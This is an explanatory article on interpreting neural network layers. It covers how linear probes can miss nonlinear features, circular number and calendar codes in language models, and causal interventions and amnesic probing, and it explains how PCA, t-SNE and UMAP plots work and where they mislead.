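The next layer converts distance back into a form that a weighted sum can use. Each of its 16 most important units for "country" is zero on the side of a line nearer the centre of the plane and grows as the activation moves outwards past that line. The lines face in different directions, so the sum of the units roughly measures distance from the centre. Two such units are enough in the simplified example. The sum relu(x − 2) + relu(−x − 2) is 0 at −1 and 1, where the texts mention a country, and 1 at −3 and 3, where they don't, so a linear readout can separate the classes.

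BlueDot probably engineered this arrangement, since it set out to publish a model with one nonlinear feature, and ordinary training seems unlikely to leave 53 units negative for almost every text at exactly that layer. The second solver suspected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear classifier for "country", but BlueDot's page doesn't explain the training. The puzzle is therefore good evidence that a network can compute with a feature that linear probes miss, but no evidence that networks often do.

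### Circular codes for digits and days

Ordinary training produces some features that don't lie along a single line. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) started from the arithmetic mistakes of Llama 3 8B, a language model. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. An answer of 633 instead of 833, for example, is far off in value but wrong in only one digit. This pattern suggests that the model represents digits separately.

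To test this, they trained a probe with two linear outputs for each digit. For a digit t, the outputs should match

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which places the ten digits evenly around a circle, with 9 next to 0. The angle of the two outputs then gives the digit. On numbers up to 2,000 that the probes had not seen, this recovered every digit correctly 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in another model, Mistral 7B. The same method in base 5 reached 67 and 72 per cent, and no other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16 per cent. Treating the whole number as one position on a very large circle almost never worked.

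The result for Llama is more surprising because its input doesn't split numbers from 0 to 999 into digits. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, while Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time.

Whether such a code is "nonlinear" depends on what the probe has to do. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found similar circles for the days of the week and months of the year. They call these features linear in the sense that they occupy a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of lying along one line. A linear probe with a separate score for each digit can read the digit from its position on a perfect circle. If the score for digit k is x·cos(2πk/10) + y·sin(2πk/10), where (x, y) is that position, the correct digit always scores highest.

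However, a linear probe can't tell odd digits from even ones using only this circle. Odd and even digits alternate around it, and a straight line can classify at most six of the ten correctly. A single weighted sum also can't give the digit's value accurately, because it would have to put 0 and 9 far apart when they are neighbours on the circle. Levy and Geva found that linear probes recovered numbers less accurately than circular probes did.

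A linear probe can also fail even when the representations have a regular pattern. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how several types of language model represent the numbers 0 to 999 at the input. All of them showed strong patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and so did a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. But linear probes could predict a number's remainder after division in only some of the models, and stayed at chance in the others. The pattern shows that the representations of numbers with different remainders differ on average. If the representations of numbers with the same remainder also vary widely, the groups can overlap too much for a linear probe to separate.

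### From decodable to used

A property is decodable from a layer if some probe can predict it from the layer's activations. The network uses the property if changing it there, and nothing else, would change the output. A probe can show only that a property is decodable, because it reads the activations without changing them. Testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention, in which the experimenter edits the activations and runs the remaining layers on the result.

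The second solver did this with the BlueDot classifier, by changing an activation's position in the plane and keeping the other 62 dimensions fixed. Moving activations inwards flipped the country answer for 82.1 per cent of texts without a country, and moving them outwards flipped it for 99.2 per cent of texts with one. The other seven answers changed only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the time. The classifier therefore uses distance from the centre almost exclusively to decide about countries.

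The solver also replaced every text's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy on "country" fell to 50.1 per cent, while the other features lost at most about two points. The solver concluded that no usable copy of the feature remained outside the plane, which seems slightly too strong. The average position is probably near the centre, where the classifier outputs "country" for any text, so a second copy outside the plane might exist but be too weak to change the output. A probe on the other 62 dimensions would help show whether there is one.

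Another check needs neither labels nor a probe. For each text, the solver calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the country output fastest. Two dimensions contained 97.3 per cent of the variation in these directions, so the classifier computes "country" from something close to a plane. The best bottleneck probe had found a similar plane, with an overlap of 0.757, where 1 means identical and two random planes would score about 0.18. Weaker probes, trained from other random starts, overlapped by only about 0.33. A probe may therefore read a feature from partly different directions than the network uses.

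Interventions on language models tend to give less clear results. Levy and Geva moved a digit's position to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, so that editing the tens digit turns 375 into 325. In an early layer of Llama, this edit made the model produce exactly the intended number 10 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the digit. A random number would be expected to match 0.1 per cent of the time, and an edit based on the number's overall value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles clearly matter, but the edit may often have failed because the model held other copies of the number, or because information had already moved elsewhere before the edit.

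### A circle that the model does not add with

Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles that represent days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use these circles to answer questions that involve counting forward through the calendar. A model might answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway round the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and later converts 14 into February. They could recover the circle of months at the position where the question names the month. At the last position, the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

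The paper's main evidence comes from swapping parts of activations between questions. Putting the part that represents the answer to "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, at layer 18, made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the reverse experiment, moving the answer from a question about months into an ordinary addition made the model give the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. It never gave a month. Month questions with the same answer also produced different numbers. For example, the model still distinguished three from fifteen at this stage, though both correspond to March.

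These results may be compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. The model could use the circle to identify the month in the question and a different representation to do the addition. It would then be using the circle, but not for the calculation that the circle's shape suggests. A claim that a network uses a property should therefore specify what the network uses that property for.

Interventions can also mislead by creating activations that no real text would produce. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between two days on the weekday circle represent times between those days. If they did, moving an activation from Wednesday towards Thursday should make the model predict a later hour. In unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less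 than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

They also looked at nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text. After they removed the shifts that surrounding words cause equally for all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. A smooth curve through seven points can therefore pass through regions where the model's activations rarely fall, and an edit that lands there may reveal little about the model's normal behaviour. This objection applies less to the edits to the BlueDot classifier, because real texts fall both at the centre of the plane and far from it.

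### Training where the property is useless

Another way to test whether decodability implies use is to train a network on a task where a given property can't help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only training examples in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help predict the answer. They made two similar sets, one in which every subject was singular and one in which every object was. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary examples.

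The probes, which had one hidden layer, did about equally well on both. The table gives their accuracy for one of the networks.

| Property | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained where the property never varied | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 50 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 50 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 50 |

Most of this information seems to have come from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In a separate comparison, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent when the same type of network started from random word vectors. Much of the information about tense was left over from the input, in the sense used for faces and X-rays.

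This experiment shows that a probe can succeed on a property that was not useful for the network's training task. It doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary examples ignores tense, since that network may have learned to use it. The control was also imperfect, because Ravichander and colleagues labelled tense automatically. Their rules agreed with an existing set of labels 89 per cent of the time, so some sentences in other tenses were probably included.

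### Erasing a property

Amnesic probing tests the trained network itself. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. They worked as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier, with weights W, that predicts the property from the activation.
2. Project the activations onto the null space of W, which removes every direction that the classifier used.
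3. Fit a new classifier to what is left, and repeat until none does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activation to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with the original.

Removing anything from an activation may do damage, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. The table shows percentage accuracies. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

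| Property | Probe | Directions removed | Words after removal | Words after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

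A probe could identify where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59 per cent of the time, yet removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions worse. BERT may use the information in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one. Removing part-of-speech information harmed the predictions much more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the word-prediction layer depends on parts of speech or on something closely related.

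The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activation, leaving only 30, and random removal was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also restored the correct labels and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 per cent for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

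The finding on phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it can't see the word. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy, but six properties are too few to say much about the relationship in general.

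Later methods remove less from the activations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) showed that the repeated projections make random changes as well as the intended ones, and that two alternatives are more precise. *LEACE* (2023) introduced one of these alternatives and repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with much smaller edits. Removing parts of speech had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, even though linear probes for them were most accurate in earlier layers. The layer where probe accuracy peaks therefore doesn't show where a property matters most. But a mild effect in an early layer doesn't prove that the property is unimportant there, since later layers may be able to recover it from information that is encoded nonlinearly.

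All of these methods erase only what a linear classifier can find. The BlueDot classifier is a counterexample to Elazar and colleagues' argument that a model can't be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance. On "country" at layer L, the probe is at chance, so amnesic probing would stop at the first step without removing anything, although the classifier's answer depends on information in that layer.

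## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw a layer in two dimensions

A two-dimensional plot of a layer can show groups that nobody thought to look for, because the experimenter doesn't have to choose a property and label examples of it, as they would to fit a probe. The usual methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Each takes a layer's activations for a set of inputs and returns two numbers per input, which give its position on the plane. Labels don't affect the positions, and people add them afterwards as colours.

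### PCA

PCA finds the flat view of the activations that keeps as much of their spread as possible. It subtracts the average activation h̄ from every activation and computes the covariance matrix

S = (1/n) Σ (h_i − h̄)(h_i − h̄)ᵀ.

The diagonal of S holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together. An eigenvector of S is a direction u for which Su = λu, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along u. PCA takes the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, u₁ and u₂, and places activation i at

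y_i = (u₁·(h_i − h̄), u₂·(h_i − h̄)).

The plot keeps a share (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλ of the total variance, and no other linear projection onto a plane keeps more. This share ranged from 5.8 to 49.1 per cent across four datasets plotted in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025).

A PCA projection can shorten distances but can't lengthen them, so two groups that are apart in the plot are also apart in the layer. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in the directions it leaves out.

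The directions of greatest spread may be unrelated to the latent variable. Suppose a layer has three units that vary independently. One follows the lighting, with a variance of 9, and another follows the object's size, with a variance of 4. The third is close to −1 for dogs and 1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value, so its variance is 1.01 if dogs and cats are equally common. PCA plots the first two units and keeps 93 per cent of the variance, but dogs and cats are completely mixed in the plot. A linear probe on the same layer would make almost no mistakes. In a milder case, a probe could read race from Glocker and colleagues' chest X-ray network, but race didn't stand out along the network's four leading directions.

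PCA can also make separate clusters overlap when there are many of them. If the centres of ten clusters are all the same distance from one another, the variance between them is spread equally over nine dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot can keep only two-ninths of it. When Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) plotted data of this kind with PCA in *Cluster and then Embed*, the clusters overlapped heavily, although they were well separated in the original ten dimensions.

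### t-SNE

Instead of preserving all distances, t-SNE tries to keep each point's near neighbours near. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, defined it in terms of probabilities. For each activation i, every other activation j gets the probability

p(j|i) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖h_i − h_k‖² / 2σ_i²),

where the sum runs over all k other than i. This falls quickly with distance, so nearly all the probability goes to near neighbours.

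The user sets the scale σ_i indirectly by choosing the perplexity, 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). If a point divided its probability evenly among 30 others, its perplexity would be 30. For each point, the program searches for the σ_i that gives the chosen perplexity, so σ_i is small where activations are dense and large where they are sparse. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended values between 5 and 50, and most software now uses 30 by default.

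Next, t-SNE averages the two directions to get one number per pair, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. This ensures that even an outlier, which no other point counts as a neighbour, has some influence on the result. Similarity on the plane follows a different curve:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.

t-SNE uses the second curve because a plane has too little room to keep all the points at their original distances, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, the shell between distance r and 2r from a point has 1,023 times the volume of the ball inside it, while on a plane the corresponding ring has only three times the area of the disc. If the near neighbours are at the right distances, the moderately distant points can't all fit at theirs.

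The second curve has a heavy tail, which lets those points spread out. If similarity on the plane fell as exp(−d²), a pair with a similarity of 0.01 before normalisation would be about 2.1 apart. With 1/(1 + d²), they are about 9.9 apart.

The positions y_i are the only things t-SNE has to learn. It chooses them to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the q_ij match the p_ij:

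KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

This loss penalises separating neighbours more than it penalises placing together points that are far apart in the layer. If a pair of neighbours should have a probability of 0.001, but the plot puts them so far apart that they get only 0.000001, the loss is about 0.0059, provided the other pairs keep their proportions. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the plot puts two distant points close together, the loss is about 0.0010, or one-sixth as much. The distant pair's own term is tiny because p_ij multiplies it. The loss comes from the other pairs, which get less probability because the q_ij must add up to 1. The penalty for separating neighbours also keeps growing as they move further apart, while the penalty for placing distant points together has a ceiling, because 1/(1 + d²) can't exceed 1.

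Gradient descent then moves the points step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for point i is

∂KL/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²),

so points that are too far apart attract each other and points that are too close repel.

Early exaggeration multiplies every p_ij by a constant during the first steps of t-SNE. In 2008 the constant was 4 for the first 50 steps, and modern programs typically use 12 for the first 250. This pulls neighbours into tight clumps, leaving empty space through which whole clumps can move to better positions.

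One of van der Maaten and Hinton's plots shows how an unlabelled subclass can appear. They applied a version of t-SNE to the pixels of handwritten digits, and the "continental" sevens, written with a bar through the stem, formed a small cluster of their own. The plot also separated the digit classes well. Giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour produced an error of 5.13 per cent in the plot, compared with 5.75 per cent using the original 784 pixels.

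### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derived their method from topology, but they also describe it as drawing a weighted graph. UMAP first finds the k nearest neighbours of each activation, where k is the setting n_neighbors. It then gives the link from i to each neighbour j the weight

v(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − r_i) / σ_i),

where d(i, j) is the distance between the activations and r_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Because of r_i, the link to the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is. UMAP combines the two directions as v_ij = v(i→j) + v(j→i) − v(i→j)·v(j→i), so two weights of 0.5 give a link of 0.75.

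On the plane, two points at distance d have the similarity

w_ij = 1 / (1 + a·d^(2b)).

Users normally set a and b through min_dist. The program fits them to a curve that equals 1 up to the distance min_dist and then falls exponentially. The positions should minimise the cross-entropy

Σ [v_ij log(v_ij / w_ij) + (1 − v_ij) log((1 − v_ij) / (1 − w_ij))].

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Almost all pairs are unlinked, and 70,000 activations form about 2.4 billion pairs, so UMAP uses negative sampling instead of computing the second term in full. Each time it pulls a point towards a neighbour, it pushes the point away from a few randomly picked others (five by default).

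A small n_neighbors shows fine detail but tends to break the data into fragments, and can make random noise look structured. A large value shows the broad shape and averages out the detail. The min_dist parameter controls how tightly points can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

Unlike PCA, standard t-SNE and UMAP don't produce a formula for the positions, so adding a new activation to a finished plot takes extra work.

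### Attraction and repulsion

UMAP plots usually have denser clusters and more white space than t-SNE plots. Popular explanations credited the cross-entropy loss or the topology, but Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, traced the difference to negative sampling. They wrote the movement of each point in both methods as a sum of pulls minus a sum of pushes:

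- t-SNE: Σ v_ij w_ij (y_j − y_i) − (n/ρZ) Σ w_ij² (y_j − y_i)
- UMAP: Σ v_ij w_ij (y_j − y_i) − γ Σ [w_ij / (d_ij² + ε)] (y_j − y_i)

In t-SNE, v_ij is n·p_ij, Z is the sum of all the w_ij, and ρ is the exaggeration factor, which is normally 1 after the early steps. The UMAP line sets a and b to 1, which barely changes its plots. If ε is also 1, the two lines differ only in the strength of the repulsion. UMAP uses ε = 0.001, but changing it to 1 also made little difference.

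For 70,000 handwritten digits, the repulsion factor n/ρZ in ordinary t-SNE is about 0.01. UMAP's stated factor γ is 1, which would spread its clusters out more than those of t-SNE if negative sampling didn't skip nearly all of the repulsion. When Böhm and colleagues computed all of it with γ = 1, repulsion dominated and the plot was poor. They had to lower γ to about 0.0001 to get the familiar UMAP picture. They conclude that UMAP's compact clusters are a lucky side effect of negative sampling.

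t-SNE can produce similar pictures if it keeps the exaggeration on until the end. The table shows the effect on the digits. The last column is the average share of an image's 15 nearest neighbours that are still among its 15 nearest on the plane.

| Exaggeration ρ | Similar to | Appearance | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard t-SNE | Ten clusters with little space between them | 34% |
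| 4 | UMAP | Compact clusters, with 4, 7 and 9 close together, and 3, 5 and 8 | 12% |
| 30 | ForceAtlas2, a graph-drawing method | Clusters joined to one another | 6% |

Stronger attraction keeps fewer exact neighbours but can show continuous structure better. Böhm and colleagues also made a chain of 20 overlapping clouds in 50 dimensions. Standard t-SNE, started from random positions, drew 20 separate clusters and lost the chain. With stronger attraction (ρ = 30), it drew the chain, but the individual clouds were almost invisible. For a layer, standard t-SNE therefore suits a search for small subclasses, while stronger attraction suits a property that varies gradually, such as an object's angle.

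Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. In t-SNE, the total similarity Z changes during the optimisation and usually ends up between 50n and 100n, where n is the number of points. Negative sampling in effect fixes a target for Z, equal to n(n − 1)/2 divided by the number of random points per pull. For the digits, this target is about 7,000n, and the plot can only approach it if neighbours move much closer together. By varying the target, they produced a gradual range of plots from t-SNE-like to UMAP-like, and they suggest looking at several plots in that range before trusting a feature seen in one.

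### Starting positions

Gradient descent can end in many arrangements, depending on where the points start. Kobak and Linderman demonstrated this in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021) with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From random positions, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a tangled web with several tears. t-SNE drew a circle when it started from the PCA plot, and UMAP did so when it started from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that takes positions from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix describing the neighbour graph.

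Kobak and Linderman were replying to a study of single cells that had found UMAP better than t-SNE at preserving the overall layout. That study had started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps. They tested both methods with both kinds of start on the same three datasets. The first results column of the table gives the range of correlations between distances in the data and distances in the plot. The second gives the range of correlations between positions in plots of random subsamples and positions in the plot of the full dataset.

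| Method | Start | Distances | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | Random | 0.18–0.36 | 0.06–0.33 |
| t-SNE | PCA | 0.28–0.66 | 0.92–0.98 |
| UMAP | Random | 0.14–0.41 | 0.21–0.24 |
| UMAP | Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30–0.70 | 0.49–0.98 |

The starting positions clearly matter more than the choice of method here. The correlations for positions are high partly because PCA gives nearly the same starting plot for a large subsample as for the full dataset. The correlations for distances don't have this problem, and they also rise. Anyone interpreting which clusters are next to each other should check how the program chose its starting positions.

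### Proofs that clusters stay apart

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE preserves clusters if they are distinct enough. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017), Linderman and Steinerberger analysed early exaggeration and showed that each cluster shrinks on the plane, but left open whether two clusters could shrink onto the same spot. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018), Arora, Hu and Kothari ruled that out by also tracking the clusters' centres.

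Their theorem assumes that each cluster has a typical squared distance b, and that no cluster is very small. For some number γ, the data must meet these conditions:

- Any two points in a cluster have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ).
- Each point has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b.

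t-SNE with early exaggeration then very probably produces a plot in which any two points of the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point of another cluster.

The conditions are less strict than they look because distances between points vary little in high dimensions. The centres of round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2). In a 512-unit layer, the separation would be roughly 5 and the radius roughly 23.

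Arora and colleagues also proved that when two clouds of points have the same centre and one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, t-SNE draws nearly all of the tighter cloud as a visible cluster. A t-SNE plot can therefore reveal a property that depends on distance from a centre. The BlueDot classifier stored "country" this way, which is why a linear probe missed it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to that classifier, because its activations differed in distance from the centre mainly within one plane.

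The proofs support the general idea of t-SNE better than they support any particular plot. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) credits later work with showing that early exaggeration behaves like spectral clustering, an established method based on the eigenvectors of a neighbour graph. But *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) notes that most of the theory uses settings that differ from normal practice. Linderman and Steinerberger's result, for example, needs an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of points, while software typically uses 12. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that even when these conditions guarantee that real clusters will appear in the plot, it may also show clusters that are not real.

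### Finding what nobody was looking for

de Bodt and colleagues argue that the plots are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. In their own work, plots of abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers, and a plot of single cells revealed that two cell types had a common precursor. Plots can also expose errors in the data. A mislabelled example may show up as a point of one colour inside a cluster of another, and duplicates may form a suspiciously tight clump.

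A point in the wrong cluster may be mislabelled, or its input may be distorted. Most of the misplaced digits in van der Maaten and Hinton's plot were distorted, and many of those were hard to identify. In a plot of a trained classifier's last hidden layer, a stray point could equally be an input that the network gets wrong, so someone has to look at the input to find the cause.

### Plotting successive layers

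Coda and colleagues note that people commonly plot hidden layers with the points coloured by class. To compare layers, a researcher passes the same inputs through the network, applies the method to each layer and puts the plots side by side. If training makes the classes more separable with depth, as Alain and Bengio's probes found, the colours should become less mixed from one plot to the next.

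Some differences between the plots of two layers don't reflect any change in the activations. The t-SNE and UMAP losses depend only on distances on the plane, so rotating or mirroring a plot doesn't affect how well it fits, and PCA's eigenvectors can point either way. A cluster can therefore jump from left to right without moving relative to the others. Starting each layer's t-SNE from the finished plot of the previous layer reduces this problem. t-SNE and UMAP also set the scale separately for each layer. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten would leave the target similarities unchanged, so these plots can't show a layer shrinking as a whole. A PCA plot can, if all layers share the same axes and the researcher hasn't standardised the activations.

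Layers of equal width can also share one plot. In GPT-2, an early language model, the length of the activations grows roughly exponentially with depth, so PCA puts the last layer far from the rest. When all activations are rescaled to the same length, PCA shows the layers moving across the plane in order of depth. t-SNE shows this movement less clearly and UMAP hardly at all, as expected, since neither method tries to preserve long distances.

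The same activations can look quite different under the three methods. De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to turn each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into a list of 768 numbers. PCA produced a fuzzy cloud without useful structure, and its two directions captured only 6.6 per cent of the variance. UMAP showed large, clearly separated clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. t-SNE emphasised smaller clusters within the topics, such as individual countries within the articles about countries.

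The comparison slightly favours UMAP. De Bodt and colleagues had no topic labels, so they coloured the points by running a clustering program on the UMAP plot, where the colours were bound to form neat patches. The same colours also formed sensible groups in the t-SNE plot, which the program didn't use. The model may still have separated the topics even though PCA shows a cloud, because the PCA plot leaves out 766 directions that hold more than 93 per cent of the variance.

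## What t-SNE and UMAP plots do not show, and how to check them

t-SNE and UMAP plots mainly show which inputs are neighbours in a layer. They give little indication of how much closer those neighbours are than everything else, which explains many of the mistakes people make when reading them.

### The same plot from different distances

Suppose someone adds the same constant C to the squared distance between every pair of activations. In t-SNE's formula for the probability p(j|i), every exponential then shrinks by the same factor:

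exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²).

This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities at each σ are therefore unchanged, and the same σ gives the chosen perplexity.

For example, if an activation has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, and 2σ² = 1, the exponentials are 0.368 and 0.018, so the probabilities are 0.953 and 0.047. Adding 100 to both squared distances does not change these probabilities. But the second neighbour, which was twice as far away as the first, is now only √(104/101), or about 1.015, times as far.

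Moving each activation √(C/2) along a new dimension of its own always produces such a shift. Any two activations then differ by √(C/2) in two of the new dimensions, which adds exactly C to their squared distance. Independent noise in many units has nearly the same effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. t-SNE therefore filters out much of this noise. Bergam and colleagues accept that this may be useful, but it also means the plot can't show how strongly the clusters stand out from the noise.

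Similarly, adding a constant to the distances themselves, rather than to their squares, leaves UMAP's link weights unchanged, because UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from all the others.

### What a t-SNE plot can hide

Bergam and colleagues used the shift to prove that the strength of a clustering can't be read from a t-SNE plot. They measured strength with the silhouette score. If a is an activation's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

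(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average score is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for barely separated ones. For any clustered dataset, there is an "impostor" dataset that has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but an average score as close to 0 as one likes. When an impostor was built for a standard dataset of 2,638 cells, the plots of the two datasets were almost impossible to tell apart.

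This is a smaller problem than it sounds for someone looking for a latent variable, because the impostor dataset keeps all the distances in the same order, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. The groups are much fainter but still exist, and a linear probe might still separate them.

Nearly identical data can also produce very different t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues showed this by taking 200 points that were all equally far apart and changing the squared distances in different ways, by no more than about 1 per cent. Points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be almost equally far apart, so this could matter for real layers. However, the researchers chose the changes deliberately, and random errors are unlikely to produce any particular picture.

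In another experiment, adding a single point to the data destroyed two clusters in a t-SNE plot. The data were 400 points from two round clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and the added point was at their overall average. In so many dimensions, the squared distance between two of the points is roughly twice the squared distance from either point to the average. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took much of the probability that t-SNE had assigned to pairs within each cluster. PCA still showed both clusters. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

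t-SNE is also bad at showing outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large dataset, a finished plot can't separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however remote that point is in the data. An outlier's probabilities p(j|i) must add up to 1 even if all its neighbours are far away, so t-SNE always pulls it towards some of them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the other records. UMAP tends to put outliers even deeper inside clusters.

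Adding new inputs to a finished UMAP plot can mislead in the same way. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) added uniformly random points to a UMAP plot of cells, and the points took on a structure similar to that of the cells. A plot made from a network's usual inputs may therefore not show that a new input is out of distribution.

### Why two dimensions are not enough

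Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents a dataset as a graph that links each point to its neighbours. A layout is faithful if, for some distance r, neighbours are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least r apart.

A two-dimensional plot cannot place all neighbours within a distance r of each other and all other pairs farther apart if some point has six neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. On a plane, at most five points can lie within r of a centre while staying more than r apart. Spaces with more dimensions have room for more such points.

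For all but a tiny share of graphs on n points, a faithful layout in ordinary Euclidean space needs at least about n/15 dimensions, or 66 for 1,000 points. Snoeck and colleagues also considered a looser rule, which lets some non-neighbours be closer together than some neighbours, and spaces that need not be Euclidean. The required number of dimensions still grows with the logarithm of n for almost all graphs. With enough points, a layout in any fixed number of dimensions will therefore misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all graphs.

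"Almost all" counts every possible graph equally, and in most of those graphs each point has about half the others as neighbours. Activations from a trained network are unlikely to form such a graph. Chains and loops fit in a few dimensions, and graphs with a small fixed number of neighbours per point need far fewer than n/15 dimensions. The result also concerns exact neighbours, so it is compatible with Arora and colleagues' proof that t-SNE can preserve well-separated clusters.

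### Cluster size, gaps and density

Cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot mean very little. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Distill, 2016) shows two round clusters, one ten times as wide as the other, that t-SNE drew at about the same size. This happens because t-SNE adjusts σ_i to the local density, which expands tight clusters and shrinks loose ones. A class whose activations have collapsed almost to a point can therefore look as wide as one whose activations have not, so t-SNE is a poor test for neural collapse.

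UMAP also adjusts its scale around each point. Chari and Pachter found small groups of mouse embryo cells in which all the cells were equally far from one another. This distance was small in some groups and large in others, but both looked equally scattered on a UMAP plot.

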